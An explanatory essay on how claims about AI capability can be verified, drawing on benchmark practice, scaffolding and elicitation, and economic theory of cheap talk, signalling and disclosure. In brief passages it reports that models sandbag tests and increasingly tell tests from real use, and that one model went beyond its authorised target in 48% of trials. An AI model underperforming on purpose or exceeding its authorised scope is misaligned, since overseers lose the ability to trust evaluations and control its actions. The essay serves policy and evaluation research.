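# Verifiable and Unverifiable Claims of AI Capability

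## What a capability claim is and who has to be convinced

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can or cannot do a given task under given conditions. AI developers make such claims when they launch a product, publish a test score or warn that a new model could help people break into computer networks. Governments make them about their own AI industries and those of other countries. Customers, rivals and regulators then have to decide what to believe, often about a system they have never used.

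*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, warns that claims of AI capability already influence regulation, investment and the use of AI in critical systems. One of its examples is OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. The people who make such claims know far more than the people who judge them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did in private tests, while outsiders often know none of this. Some of that secrecy legitimately protects trade secrets or security, but a developer who exaggerates can give the same reasons for withholding information.

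### Models, tests and set-ups

The core of an AI system is a program called the model, which takes an input, such as a question or a photograph, and computes an output. The output depends on the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts as the model works through examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study it and alter it. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's computers and get outputs back without receiving the weights.

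A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models get comparable scores. The score depends both on the model and on elicitation, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out the best a model can do. Much of that effort usually goes into the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that has to write a program in one go is at a disadvantage against the same model with a scaffold that runs the program, returns the error messages and allows another try.

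This is why the words "under given conditions" belong in the definition. A capability claim without the elicitation details is really a claim about one test configuration (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). Professional testers haven't settled how to report these details. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

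### Where the term "verifiable claims" comes from

The term "verifiable claim" came into AI policy from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco and had 59 authors from universities, companies and civil society. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. It distinguishes this usage, which does not require certainty, from formal verification, in which a mathematical proof settles a technical claim.

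*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) is mainly about safety and conduct. Many AI companies had published ethical principles by then, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. The report therefore opens with questions about behaviour. Can a user check the privacy protection that a translation service promises? Can a regulator trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident? Can a developer verify that competitors aren't cutting corners? The report recommends ten mechanisms, including outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws, and secure hardware, mostly to answer questions like these. It hardly discusses how capable a system is, although it says that safety, security, fairness and privacy are not the only things worth verifying.

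Brundage and colleagues caution that the more general a claim is, the harder it is to verify. A score on one safety metric is easy to check, but the public mostly cares about safety in general, which isn't easy to check. Almost the same caveat applies to capability. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly (accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which they can't (intelligence). An afternoon of arithmetic tests could support or refute the claim "Model A can serve as a calculator", but no number of correct answers could settle whether Model A is intelligent.

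The 2020 definition doesn't specify who does the checking, which matters a great deal for capability claims. Under a stricter and more useful definition, a claim is verifiable when a *named audience* can test it without relying on the claimant's word.

### Who has to be convinced

Customers are the easiest audience to convince. With API access, they can try a model on their own work and see whether it handles their invoices, for example, without a theory of its general abilities. Investors have a harder time judging a company's claims because their investment depends on things a product trial doesn't reveal, such as whether the company is ahead of its rivals and how much the next model will cost.

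Rival laboratories have the expertise to test a model rigorously and reason to suspect a bluff. They are also the audience from which the claimant most wants to keep its method secret. Giving them enough access to verify the claim may also let them copy some of the model's capabilities, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

The claimant's own government can offer confidentiality and, in some cases, the force of law, which a rival can't. During 2026 the US government also began to influence who else could examine new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) carried a July CNBC report that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, though a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.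 Developers had previously made that choice themselves. Anthropic had given its Mythos model to a handful of partners, and OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Partners with access could test the developer's claims about a model, but everyone else had to rely on the word of the developer or a partner.

Foreign governments are in the weakest position to verify capability claims, even when they are allies. In September 2026 the White House wanted US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Press reports said the British institute would not get the models, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month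 that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Under that arrangement, US officials can verify claims about a model that their British counterparts cannot. China's government also wants a say in who may use frontier models (Li, 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers*), so this kind of split may well become common.

Adversaries face a further difficulty, which Brundage and colleagues took from the history of arms control. No higher authority can punish a state for a false declaration. A state that can't check what another is doing may assume that the other is cheating, and cheat as well to avoid falling behind. A state often has to prove a negative claim, either that it does not have some dangerous system or that its system cannot do some dangerous thing.

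### "It can" and "it cannot"

Claims that a system can't do something are much harder to support than claims that it can. If a system completes a task once, and the record rules out human help and leaked answers, then the system can do that task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls this a lower bound on the system's capability. A lower bound may not carry over to other kinds of problems. A model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but it could do better or worse on real networks, where the problems don't come from the set.

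When a system fails a test, the result may understate what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart give an example, now an old one, from a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Testers found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. A second team, working on a project called Naptime, put a new scaffold around the same model without changing its weights. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt, and 100% when the team allowed several attempts, which is twenty times the original result.

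Testers try only a few of the set-ups that anyone could ever build around a model. Their best score can't exceed the best score possible across all set-ups, and the test results don't show how large the gap is. So the claim that a model cannot do something depends on believing that the testers tried about as hard as anyone will. A developer who wants the answer to be "cannot" has an incentive not to try very hard, and outsiders may not be able to tell, because a lazy test and a thorough one can both produce a score of zero.

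It also rests on the belief that the model showed its full ability when tested. Models sometimes perform below their ability in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that experiments have produced this effect, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Testers can respond with fine-tuning, which is extra training to bring out what the model can do. According to Barnett and Thiergart, this might work where people can supply examples of success to train on. It fails for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody has such examples.

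A failed test can still support a narrower negative claim, as Barnett and Thiergart allow. If the worry is misuse by people, testers need to be better than attackers at getting the model to do harm, but they don't need to find everything it could ever do. They might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart think the evaluations of 2024 fell well short of that standard, and that the advantage mostly disappears once the weights are public, because attackers can then do whatever the testers did. Still, others can examine the claim that "a skilled team with these tools and this budget failed" and try to do better. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System (2026)* recommends roughly this form of claim. It says developers should publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions,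 and outside parties should get the resources to try what the developer didn't.

Developers have started to back away from claiming that their models cannot do something. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their tests, that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The companies released the models with extra safeguards, as if the models could give that help. This is a sensible way to treat an unproven "cannot" when being wrong could do great harm, but it doesn't establish what the models can do.

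### Claims that running the model won't settle

The claims so far have been about performance, which is naturally tested by running the system. Several other kinds of claim are also called capability claims, but the model's outputs are not the right evidence for them.

A model's answers don't reveal its training cost, since a model that cost $5 million and one that cost $500 million could give identical answers. Checking a claim to have trained a model cheaply therefore requires accounts and hardware records, or a replication. Brundage and colleagues favoured replication, and wanted governments to buy academics enough computing power to attempt it. That has become hard for frontier models, whose development costs Bengio and colleagues put in the hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. However, rivals most want to check claims of surprisingly low cost, and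 those are inexpensive to replicate if they are true and the recipe is public. A failed replication proves less than a successful one, since the people who tried may have done it badly.

Computing power is separate from cost, because prices differ between buyers and over time. The evidence is the number of chips used and the hours they ran. Brundage and colleagues thought standard reporting might be feasible, since more and more of the work happens in very large data centres with few owners. They were unsure who should see the reports and suggested that auditors might do so on the public's behalf.

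A claim about when a system did something needs evidence from that time. Suppose a laboratory announces in July that its system solved a problem in March, before a rival published the answer in June. Running the system in July shows only what it can do in July, and by then the rival's answer may be in its training data. The laboratory needs a record from March that it could not have altered since.

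Outsiders cannot run unreleased models, and according to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released to the public may still fall under the European Union's AI Act, in which case a developer could need to convince a foreign regulator about a system the regulator has no ordinary way to access. The developer's evidence must also show that the result came from the model in question, since an impressive output could have come from a different model or from an employee.

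### The forms of evidence

A claimant can offer any of the following, alone or in combination:

- Bare announcement: the developer states a result and gives nobody the means to check it.
- Open weights: anyone can download the model and run their own tests.
- API access: outsiders send in tasks of their own choosing and see the outputs, but not the weights.
- Outside evaluation: a certifier, meaning a third party that tests a system and vouches for the result, gets access that the public lacks.
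- Public leaderboard: an organiser ranks many models by the same procedure.
- Publicly checkable result: the developer releases something that the system produced, such as a mathematical proof, and readers check it without touching the model.
- Hash commitment: a short published code fixes a secret document now, and anyone can check the document against it once the developer reveals it.
- Zero-knowledge proof: cryptography shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secret behind it.
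- Trusted execution environment: a sealed part of a chip runs a program privately and signs a statement of what it ran.

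## How much an unsupported announcement can tell a rival

An unsupported announcement takes almost no money or effort to make, and a rival usually can't check it. Economists call this kind of message cheap talk. It is often worthless, but Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, suspect that people share most of what they know through such informal talk. It works when misleading the listener would also hurt the speaker, but becomes unreliable when the speaker would gain from doing so.

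### When talk is enough

In Farrell and Rabin's example, an employer can offer a job applicant, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one, but can't observe her ability. In the first version, Sally would find the undemanding job boring if her ability were high and the demanding one stressful if it were low. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can simply ask her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better and the employer can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

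A laboratory addressing a rival is usually in Sally's second situation. Say the rival thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the laboratory is strong, meaning that it really has the system it describes. Strong and weak laboratories both gain from being believed (the rival might drop a project, or offer better terms in a deal), so both make the announcement. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rival's new belief:

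0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

Each 1 is the probability that a laboratory of that type makes the announcement. Because both types always announce, the belief stays at 0.3. If weak laboratories announced only half the time, an announcement would raise it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. But a weak laboratory could then improve its standing by always announcing, and once they all did, the belief would return to 0.3. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) give the general result that no stable pattern of talk carries information if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth.

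Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, talk can carry rough information, though not exact information. For example, a laboratory's ability might lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a partner company might plan to give it as much of a joint project as it seems able to handle. The laboratory would like the partner to overestimate it by 0.1, which would win it more work without leaving it with far more than it could handle. An exact figure would be useless, because the laboratory would inflate it and the partner would know. But the laboratory could still credibly make one of two vague statements, "we are below 0.3" or "we are above 0.3".

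The partner assumes the midpoint of whichever range the laboratory announces, 0.15 for the low range or 0.65 for the high one. A laboratory at 0.2 would like to pass for 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it announces the low range. A laboratory at exactly 0.3 would like to pass for 0.4, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so either announcement suits it equally well and the line between the ranges falls at 0.3. If laboratories wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the line would drop to zero and the partner would learn nothing from the announcement.

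A partner can have reason to give some weight to a vague boast that a rival has reason to ignore. But rivals also share some interests. For example, a laboratory that warns a competitor about a flaw in software they both run has little to gain by inventing the flaw.

It also matters which way the speaker would like to mislead. A company raising money wants to look strong, so its admission that a model failed is more believable than its report that a model succeeded. A government that fears an attack on its AI programme may want to look weak, and then its modest statements are the ones to discount. (All this assumes ruthless speakers. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.)

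### When a demonstration costs the weak more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes how able job applicants can distinguish themselves when employers won't simply take their word for it. They can do something that less able applicants would find too costly to copy, such as getting a degree. Economists call this a costly signal. The argument depends on the signal costing less for people with more ability. If it costs everyone the same, applicants who face the same reward make the same choice, and the employer still can't tell them apart.

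Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any laboratory, and a laboratory can stage a demonstration in which outsiders set hard problems and see the answers. The demonstration costs a strong laboratory 4 and a weak one 12, perhaps because the weak one would have to secretly hire experts to solve the problems. The strong laboratory gains 6 by staging it, while the weak one would lose 2 and so doesn't try. A rival can therefore raise its belief that the laboratory is strong from 0.3 to 1 if it sees the demonstration, and lower it to 0 if it doesn't.

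The demonstration is informative because the prize, 10, lies between what it costs the two laboratories. A lavish launch event that costs either laboratory 4 would prove nothing, because both would hold one. A new data centre is closer to the launch event than to the demonstration, since the chips cost about the same whoever buys them. Building one shows that the company has money and that somebody there expects to use the chips.

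A demonstration is weaker evidence when a laboratory has more to gain from being believed. If being believed is worth 15 and a demonstration costs a weak laboratory 12, a weak laboratory that passes for strong comes out 3 ahead, so some will bluff. If the benefit is proportional to the rival's belief, so that a belief of 0.5 is worth 7.5, bluffing spreads until about one weak laboratory in nine does it. At that point, the rival's belief after a demonstration has fallen from 1 to 0.8, although the demonstration itself is unchanged, and the benefit has fallen to 12, which only covers the weak laboratory's cost.

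Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. In one of Spence's examples, half the workers produce 2 and half produce 1, so without signalling they all earn 1.5. Once employers use education to tell them apart, the less able earn 1, and the more able earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 of it on education. Spence also found that a prerequisite can persist while conveying nothing, because anyone who skips it looks bad. Some of the test scores that accompany model launches may have become prerequisites of this kind.

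A strong laboratory may also have no signal that costs enough to be convincing but less than being believed is worth. Spence illustrated this with an example in which people could buy only one unit of education or three. One unit cost too little to distinguish anybody, and three cost more than they were worth. A laboratory has the same problem if its only choices are a press release, which costs nothing, and publishing its weights, which might cost it 11 when being believed is worth 10.

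### What a laboratory's silence means

Rivals also have to interpret laboratories that show nothing. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk, where speakers can say anything, and "verifiable disclosure", where they can withhold information but can't lie. Work on verifiable disclosure began with two papers from 1981. In these models, listeners interpret silence unfavorably.

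Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines sellers of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Sellers know how many apples are in each box, and buyers can count them afterwards and hold the seller to the label. If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. They should likewise conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller with the fullest box discloses first, then the seller with the next fullest has to disclose to avoid being lumped with the rest, and so on down, a process economists call unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may hide facts but not misstate them. Because the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" about anything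 missing, the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Applied directly to AI, this result would let a rival treat every silent laboratory as having nothing, but it depends on some demanding conditions. Buyers must be able to check the statement. In Grossman's account, they can check the weight of a diamond but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Disclosure must also be free, and, as Milgrom specifies, the listener must be able to detect that the speaker is holding something back.

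Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, dropped the condition that disclosure is free. Let a laboratory's quality lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and suppose a rival values a silent laboratory at the average quality of those that stay silent. Showing proof costs k, which for an AI laboratory consists mostly of what the proof gives away. A laboratory of quality q that discloses is left with q − k. If everyone below some threshold t stays silent, the silent ones average t/2. A laboratory exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, so

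t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k.

With k = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and the weakest 40% of laboratories stay silent. The unravelling starts as before but then stalls. While everyone is silent, the rival values each laboratory at 0.5, so those above 0.7 gain by proving their value, even after k is subtracted. Once they disclose, the average among the silent laboratories falls to 0.35, and disclosure becomes worthwhile for those above 0.55. The next cut-off is 0.475, and the process settles at 0.4. The remaining laboratories average 0.2, and even the best of them would not gain by disclosing. If k were 0.05, only the weakest 10% would stay silent. If k were 0.5 or above, no laboratory would disclose, and the rival would learn nothing from silence.

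A laboratory's silence is more suspicious when it could easily have published evidence. A company that already sells access to a model could easily publish its score on a standard public test, so a missing score deserves something like Milgrom's scepticism. Silence about an unreleased system built with a secret method is less suspicious, because proof might help rivals copy the system, and even an excellent developer could prefer to say nothing.

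Silence is even less damning when the rival doesn't know whether the laboratory has any proof to show. Suppose disclosure has no drawback, but there is an even chance that the laboratory hasn't run the test. Laboratories with results below about 0.41 can then stay silent and be mistaken for those with no results. The average silent laboratory is also at about 0.41, not far below the rival's initial estimate of 0.5. The best laboratories may also have the most to lose from disclosure. If a laboratory at 0.95 had to reveal a method worth 0.8 to prove its result, disclosure would leave it with 0.15, so it would do better to stay silent and be mistaken for a weak laboratory at 0.2. Verrecchia's division, in which weak laboratories stay silent and strong ones disclose, holds only if every laboratory faces the same k and none is under a government order not to disclose.

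### A record of past announcements

Spence wrote about job applicants, who appear in the market too rarely to build a reputation, and treated signalling costs as a substitute for one. AI laboratories make announcements every few months, so rivals can check whether earlier ones proved accurate.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Sobel studied a listener who doesn't know whether an informant is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can do well by telling the truth about minor matters for a while, then using the trust it has earned to tell one large lie. The enemy gains more from the lie if it has been honest for longer.

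The rival in the earlier example gives the laboratory a 0.3 chance of being strong. A scrupulous laboratory announces only what is true, while an unscrupulous one announces regardless. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the laboratory is scrupulous, an announcement raises the rival's belief that it is strong to 0.46. If the rival is 90% sure that the laboratory is scrupulous, the belief rises to 0.81. The same unsupported press release can therefore be close to useless from one company and fairly convincing from another, depending on how scrupulous the rival thinks each company is.

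True boasts do little to earn that 90%, at least in this example, because an unscrupulous laboratory with a real success would have announced it too. The two kinds of laboratory behave differently after a failure, so a laboratory that publishes its disappointing results earns more trust for its next good one than a laboratory that has reported only successes.

How well reputation deters a laboratory from lying depends on how much it would gain from the lie and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a laboratory expects to make five more announcements, each worth 3 to it if rivals believe it, and that nobody will believe it again once it is caught lying. Exposure would then lose it 15. If exposure is certain, the laboratory loses more than it gains from a false claim worth 10. If the chance of exposure is only half, the expected loss is 7.5 and the laboratory comes out ahead. It comes out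 ahead with a false claim worth 20 even if exposure is certain. Reputation should therefore work tolerably well for a product that customers will have next month, but it works badly for a system that nobody outside will ever use, or for a claim worth more to the laboratory than being believed in future.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

Most announcements reach investors and regulators as well as rivals, and the presence of these other audiences can make a statement more or less believable. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) uses the example of a firm that faces both a possible competitor and the capital market. The firm would always like to scare off the competitor, so the competitor can't believe anything the firm says in private. Suppose the firm has reason to be honest with the capital market. If it cares more about its access to capital, its public statements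 will be honest and the competitor can learn from them, which Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline. If it cares more about scaring off the competitor, the capital market can't believe its public statements either, which they call subversion.

In mutual discipline, a speaker who would lie to each audience in private is honest when both are listening. This requires the speaker to have opposite incentives with the two audiences. An AI laboratory, for example, might want investors to think it strong and regulators to think it weak. Suppose investors' confidence is worth 10 to a strong laboratory, which can put the money to use, but only 4 to a weak one, and that regulators will impose restrictions costing 6 on any laboratory they think strong. In public, a strong laboratory gains 4 by claiming to be strong (10 − 6), while a weak one would lose 2 (4 − 6). Only the strong laboratory makes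 the claim, so a rival who overhears it can believe it.

This is Spence's arrangement again, with the regulator supplying the cost. Opposed interests aren't enough to produce it, however. If investors' confidence were worth 10 to weak laboratories as well, they would all claim to be strong, accept the restrictions and still come out 4 ahead. That bears on a common kind of AI announcement, in which a developer warns that its own model is dangerous. The warning looks like a confession against interest, since it invites regulation. But it also tells investors that the model is powerful, and a rival can't give it much weight without some idea of which effect the developer cares about more. (Investors may bring a discipline of their own, because a company that misleads them can face penalties for fraud, and its statements to them are then not entirely cheap.)

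Later work supports the general idea. Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, extended the analysis to Crawford and Sobel's setting and found that a speaker who combines public and private messages can sometimes convey more than one who uses either alone. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested such games in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information when honest communication was possible in theory than when it wasn't, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

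A company may also reach an audience it wasn't thinking about. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Sunk costs, tied hands and powerful AI

International relations scholars have developed their own version of costly signalling, mostly to explain how a state can make a threat believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A government sinks costs when it spends money now that it can't recover, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalised later if it breaks its word, for example by making a public promise that voters will remember. Mobilising troops does some of both,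 since it costs money immediately and changes what a war would cost.

Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are those the sender pays up front but can partly recover later by behaving in a certain way. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Their examples concern what states and companies intend to do. The last column of the table shows how each kind of cost could affect the credibility of a claim about capability.

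| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example in AI | Use for a capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Good if someone can later show the claim to be false |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Heavy investment in testing facilities | Shows money and confidence |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Accounting tools for the AI chips in data centres | Bears on computing power more than performance |
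| Reducible | Now, partly recoverable | Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret | Good if only a capable laboratory can recover the money |

CSET's three case studies cover military AI, governments' promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' decisions about releasing language models. CSET warns that sending a signal can harm a government in ways it didn't intend, and that companies may not see the downsides of signaling as governments do.

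Patell and Guest are more pessimistic about the hardest case, in which the United States tries to convince other states that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so avoid provoking a preventive attack. One obstacle, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal sent today has to predict how the sender will behave when it is far stronger and a loss that looks large now may be trivial. The other, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and old ones may grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach.

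Sunk costs fail badly as a signal of restraint, because they work only if the honest sender is willing to spend more than the impostor. An aggressive state gains more from a reputation for restraint than a restrained state does, since it avoids the attack and also gets to dominate everyone afterwards. If the reputation is worth 10 to the restrained state and 100 to the aggressive one, the aggressive state will match anything the restrained one is willing to spend. Tied hands work a little better, but the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed the gains from dominance, and voters may not want to punish a broken promise to an adversary.

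Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a neutral party holds and the state forfeits if it misbehaves, though these might also be small compared with what the state could gain. They add that the task is easier if adversaries doubt that such dominance is possible, since a modest increase in their confidence might then be enough to prevent an attack.

### From intentions to capability

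Most other work on signalling in AI is also about conduct. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) covers how developers show that their work benefits society. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (Brundage) covers how they might show that they aren't a danger to others. Only some of this work carries over well to capability.

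A claim to be *able* to do something is the easier kind to signal. Patell and Guest's type shift problem mostly disappears, because a laboratory that could solve a problem in March can normally still solve it in June, whoever is in charge. The power shift problem also shrinks, because an aggressive state can always buy the appearance of restraint if it is rich enough, but a weak laboratory may be unable to produce a certain result however much it spends. If no human can do the task, the laboratory cannot fake the result with hidden experts, and the evidence holds up however much is at stake. This is true only of demonstrations that a weak laboratory could not fake. Rosenstock asks of any signal how hard it is to send without doing the thing it stands for, which is a good test to apply to a polished video of a model at work.

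Deposits also work better for backing claims of capability than promises of restraint. A laboratory could give money to a neutral party, which would return it only if the laboratory's model passed a named test within a month. A strong laboratory would lose almost nothing, while a weak one would lose the whole deposit. The deposit would only have to exceed what a laboratory could gain from a month of bluffing, whereas one backing a promise of restraint would have to exceed the value of ruling the world. Both sides would have to accept the test, however, and the announcement would then no longer be unsupported.

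Costly acts have a further limitation that is missing from the basic signaling models, which assume that senders know their own type. A state presumably has some idea of what it intends, but a laboratory can be honestly wrong about what its system can do, because test results depend heavily on how the testers ran the system. When a company stakes its money or reputation on a claim, rivals learn that its managers believe the claim, but they still have to judge whether the managers have good evidence for it.

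A failed test can't show that a system *cannot* do something, because a strong laboratory can easily imitate a weak one by failing on purpose. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, such as a laboratory that chooses deceptively which model to show its auditors. This would at least make lying riskier. It might also help with a difficulty that Patell and Guest raise, that an adversary has to rule out systems it has never heard of.

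## Stating a claim so that it can be tested

A deposit that depends on a named test only works if both sides agree on what counts as passing. "Our model can break into computer networks" doesn't tell a rival what to test. A testable version might read: "The 3 November release of Model A, with a command line and a debugger but no internet access, exploited 30 of 50 software flaws. It had one attempt and two million tokens (word fragments) per flaw. An attempt succeeded if the model's code ran on the target machine. An outside firm picked the flaws from those that came to light after the model's training ended." That version answers seven questions:

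- Model version: which release was it, with which settings and safeguards?
- Scaffold and tools: what software surrounded the model?
- Token budget: how much could the model read and write per task, and at what price?
- Attempts: how many tries did it get, and did every try count?
- Scoring rule: what counted as success, and who or what did the grading?
- Choice of questions: who picked them, and how?
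- Training data: could the model have seen the questions or answers before?

Two 2026 audits suggest that developers often leave such questions open. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Chaudhury scored the claims on a six-field rubric for reproducibility and found only 21% of them, about 13 claims, directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and missing access to the material needed to repeat it. A developer could fix the first two with a few hours of editing, but fixing the third may require releasing material it has kept private.

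Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different standard. It audited 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that accompany models) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% had no substantiation, and about 42% fell in between. Safety claims were the least well supported, at 26.3%. The two studies' headline figures measure different things, because a document can support a claim reasonably well without letting anyone repeat the test.

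### The model and what surrounds it

A product name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence giving these results doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without the safeguards. If it had them, they could account for some of the improvement.

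The scaffold can matter even more than the version. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests models on interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but with a special test set-up that ARC Prize calls a provider adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

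Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap between scores in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The score with the adapter was 99.9%, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score.

Changing the scaffold added 30 to 37 points, while the newer model scored only 7.6 points higher than the older one on the standard scaffold. Comparing scores from different scaffolds can even reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard scaffold, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the same scaffold but lower than the 100% Astra scored on the other one.

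Constantin (2026) credits the scaffold (or "harness") with the September result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That seems a little overstated, because the same scaffold around a much weaker model would presumably have scored less. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's own tools may reasonably care more about the higher score, and someone comparing companies needs to know which score they are looking at.

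A model can also score higher by working longer, so a developer who omits the token budget can let readers assume that they will get an expensive result at the ordinary price. ARC Prize reported that its 62.7% run cost $26,000. OpenAI reported the time per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75, so readers can tell that the new model didn't score higher by taking longer.

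### One success in ten tries, or ten in ten

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try. The chance that it solves the task at least once in ten independent tries is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 = 0.89.

A developer could therefore report 20% or 89% for the same model on the same task. The 89% figure assumes that the ten tries are independent. If the model always solves one task in five and never solves the other four, it scores 20% whether it gets one try or ten. A reader therefore can't convert one figure into the other, so the developer should report both.

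The 89% is useful in practice when the user can tell which try succeeded. An attacker can run ten exploits and see which one works. But a patient given ten diagnoses, one of them correct, is not much better off than before, because the patient can't easily tell which one it is.

Developers can also repeat a whole test and report the best run. If a model has an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks, its average score is 50%, but the best of ten runs will average about 61%.

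Requiring success on every try lowers scores instead. At 97% per try, four independent tries all succeed 89% of the time, and sixteen all succeed only 61% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of consistency. Its 544 questions are easy for people (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them) and come in families of four close variants. The Google team tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and reached 100% on a lenient measure that required only one success among several tries. On a strict measure that required correct answers across repeated runs and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the top strict score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. For the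 least consistent of the 18 models, the lenient and strict scores were 80 points apart.

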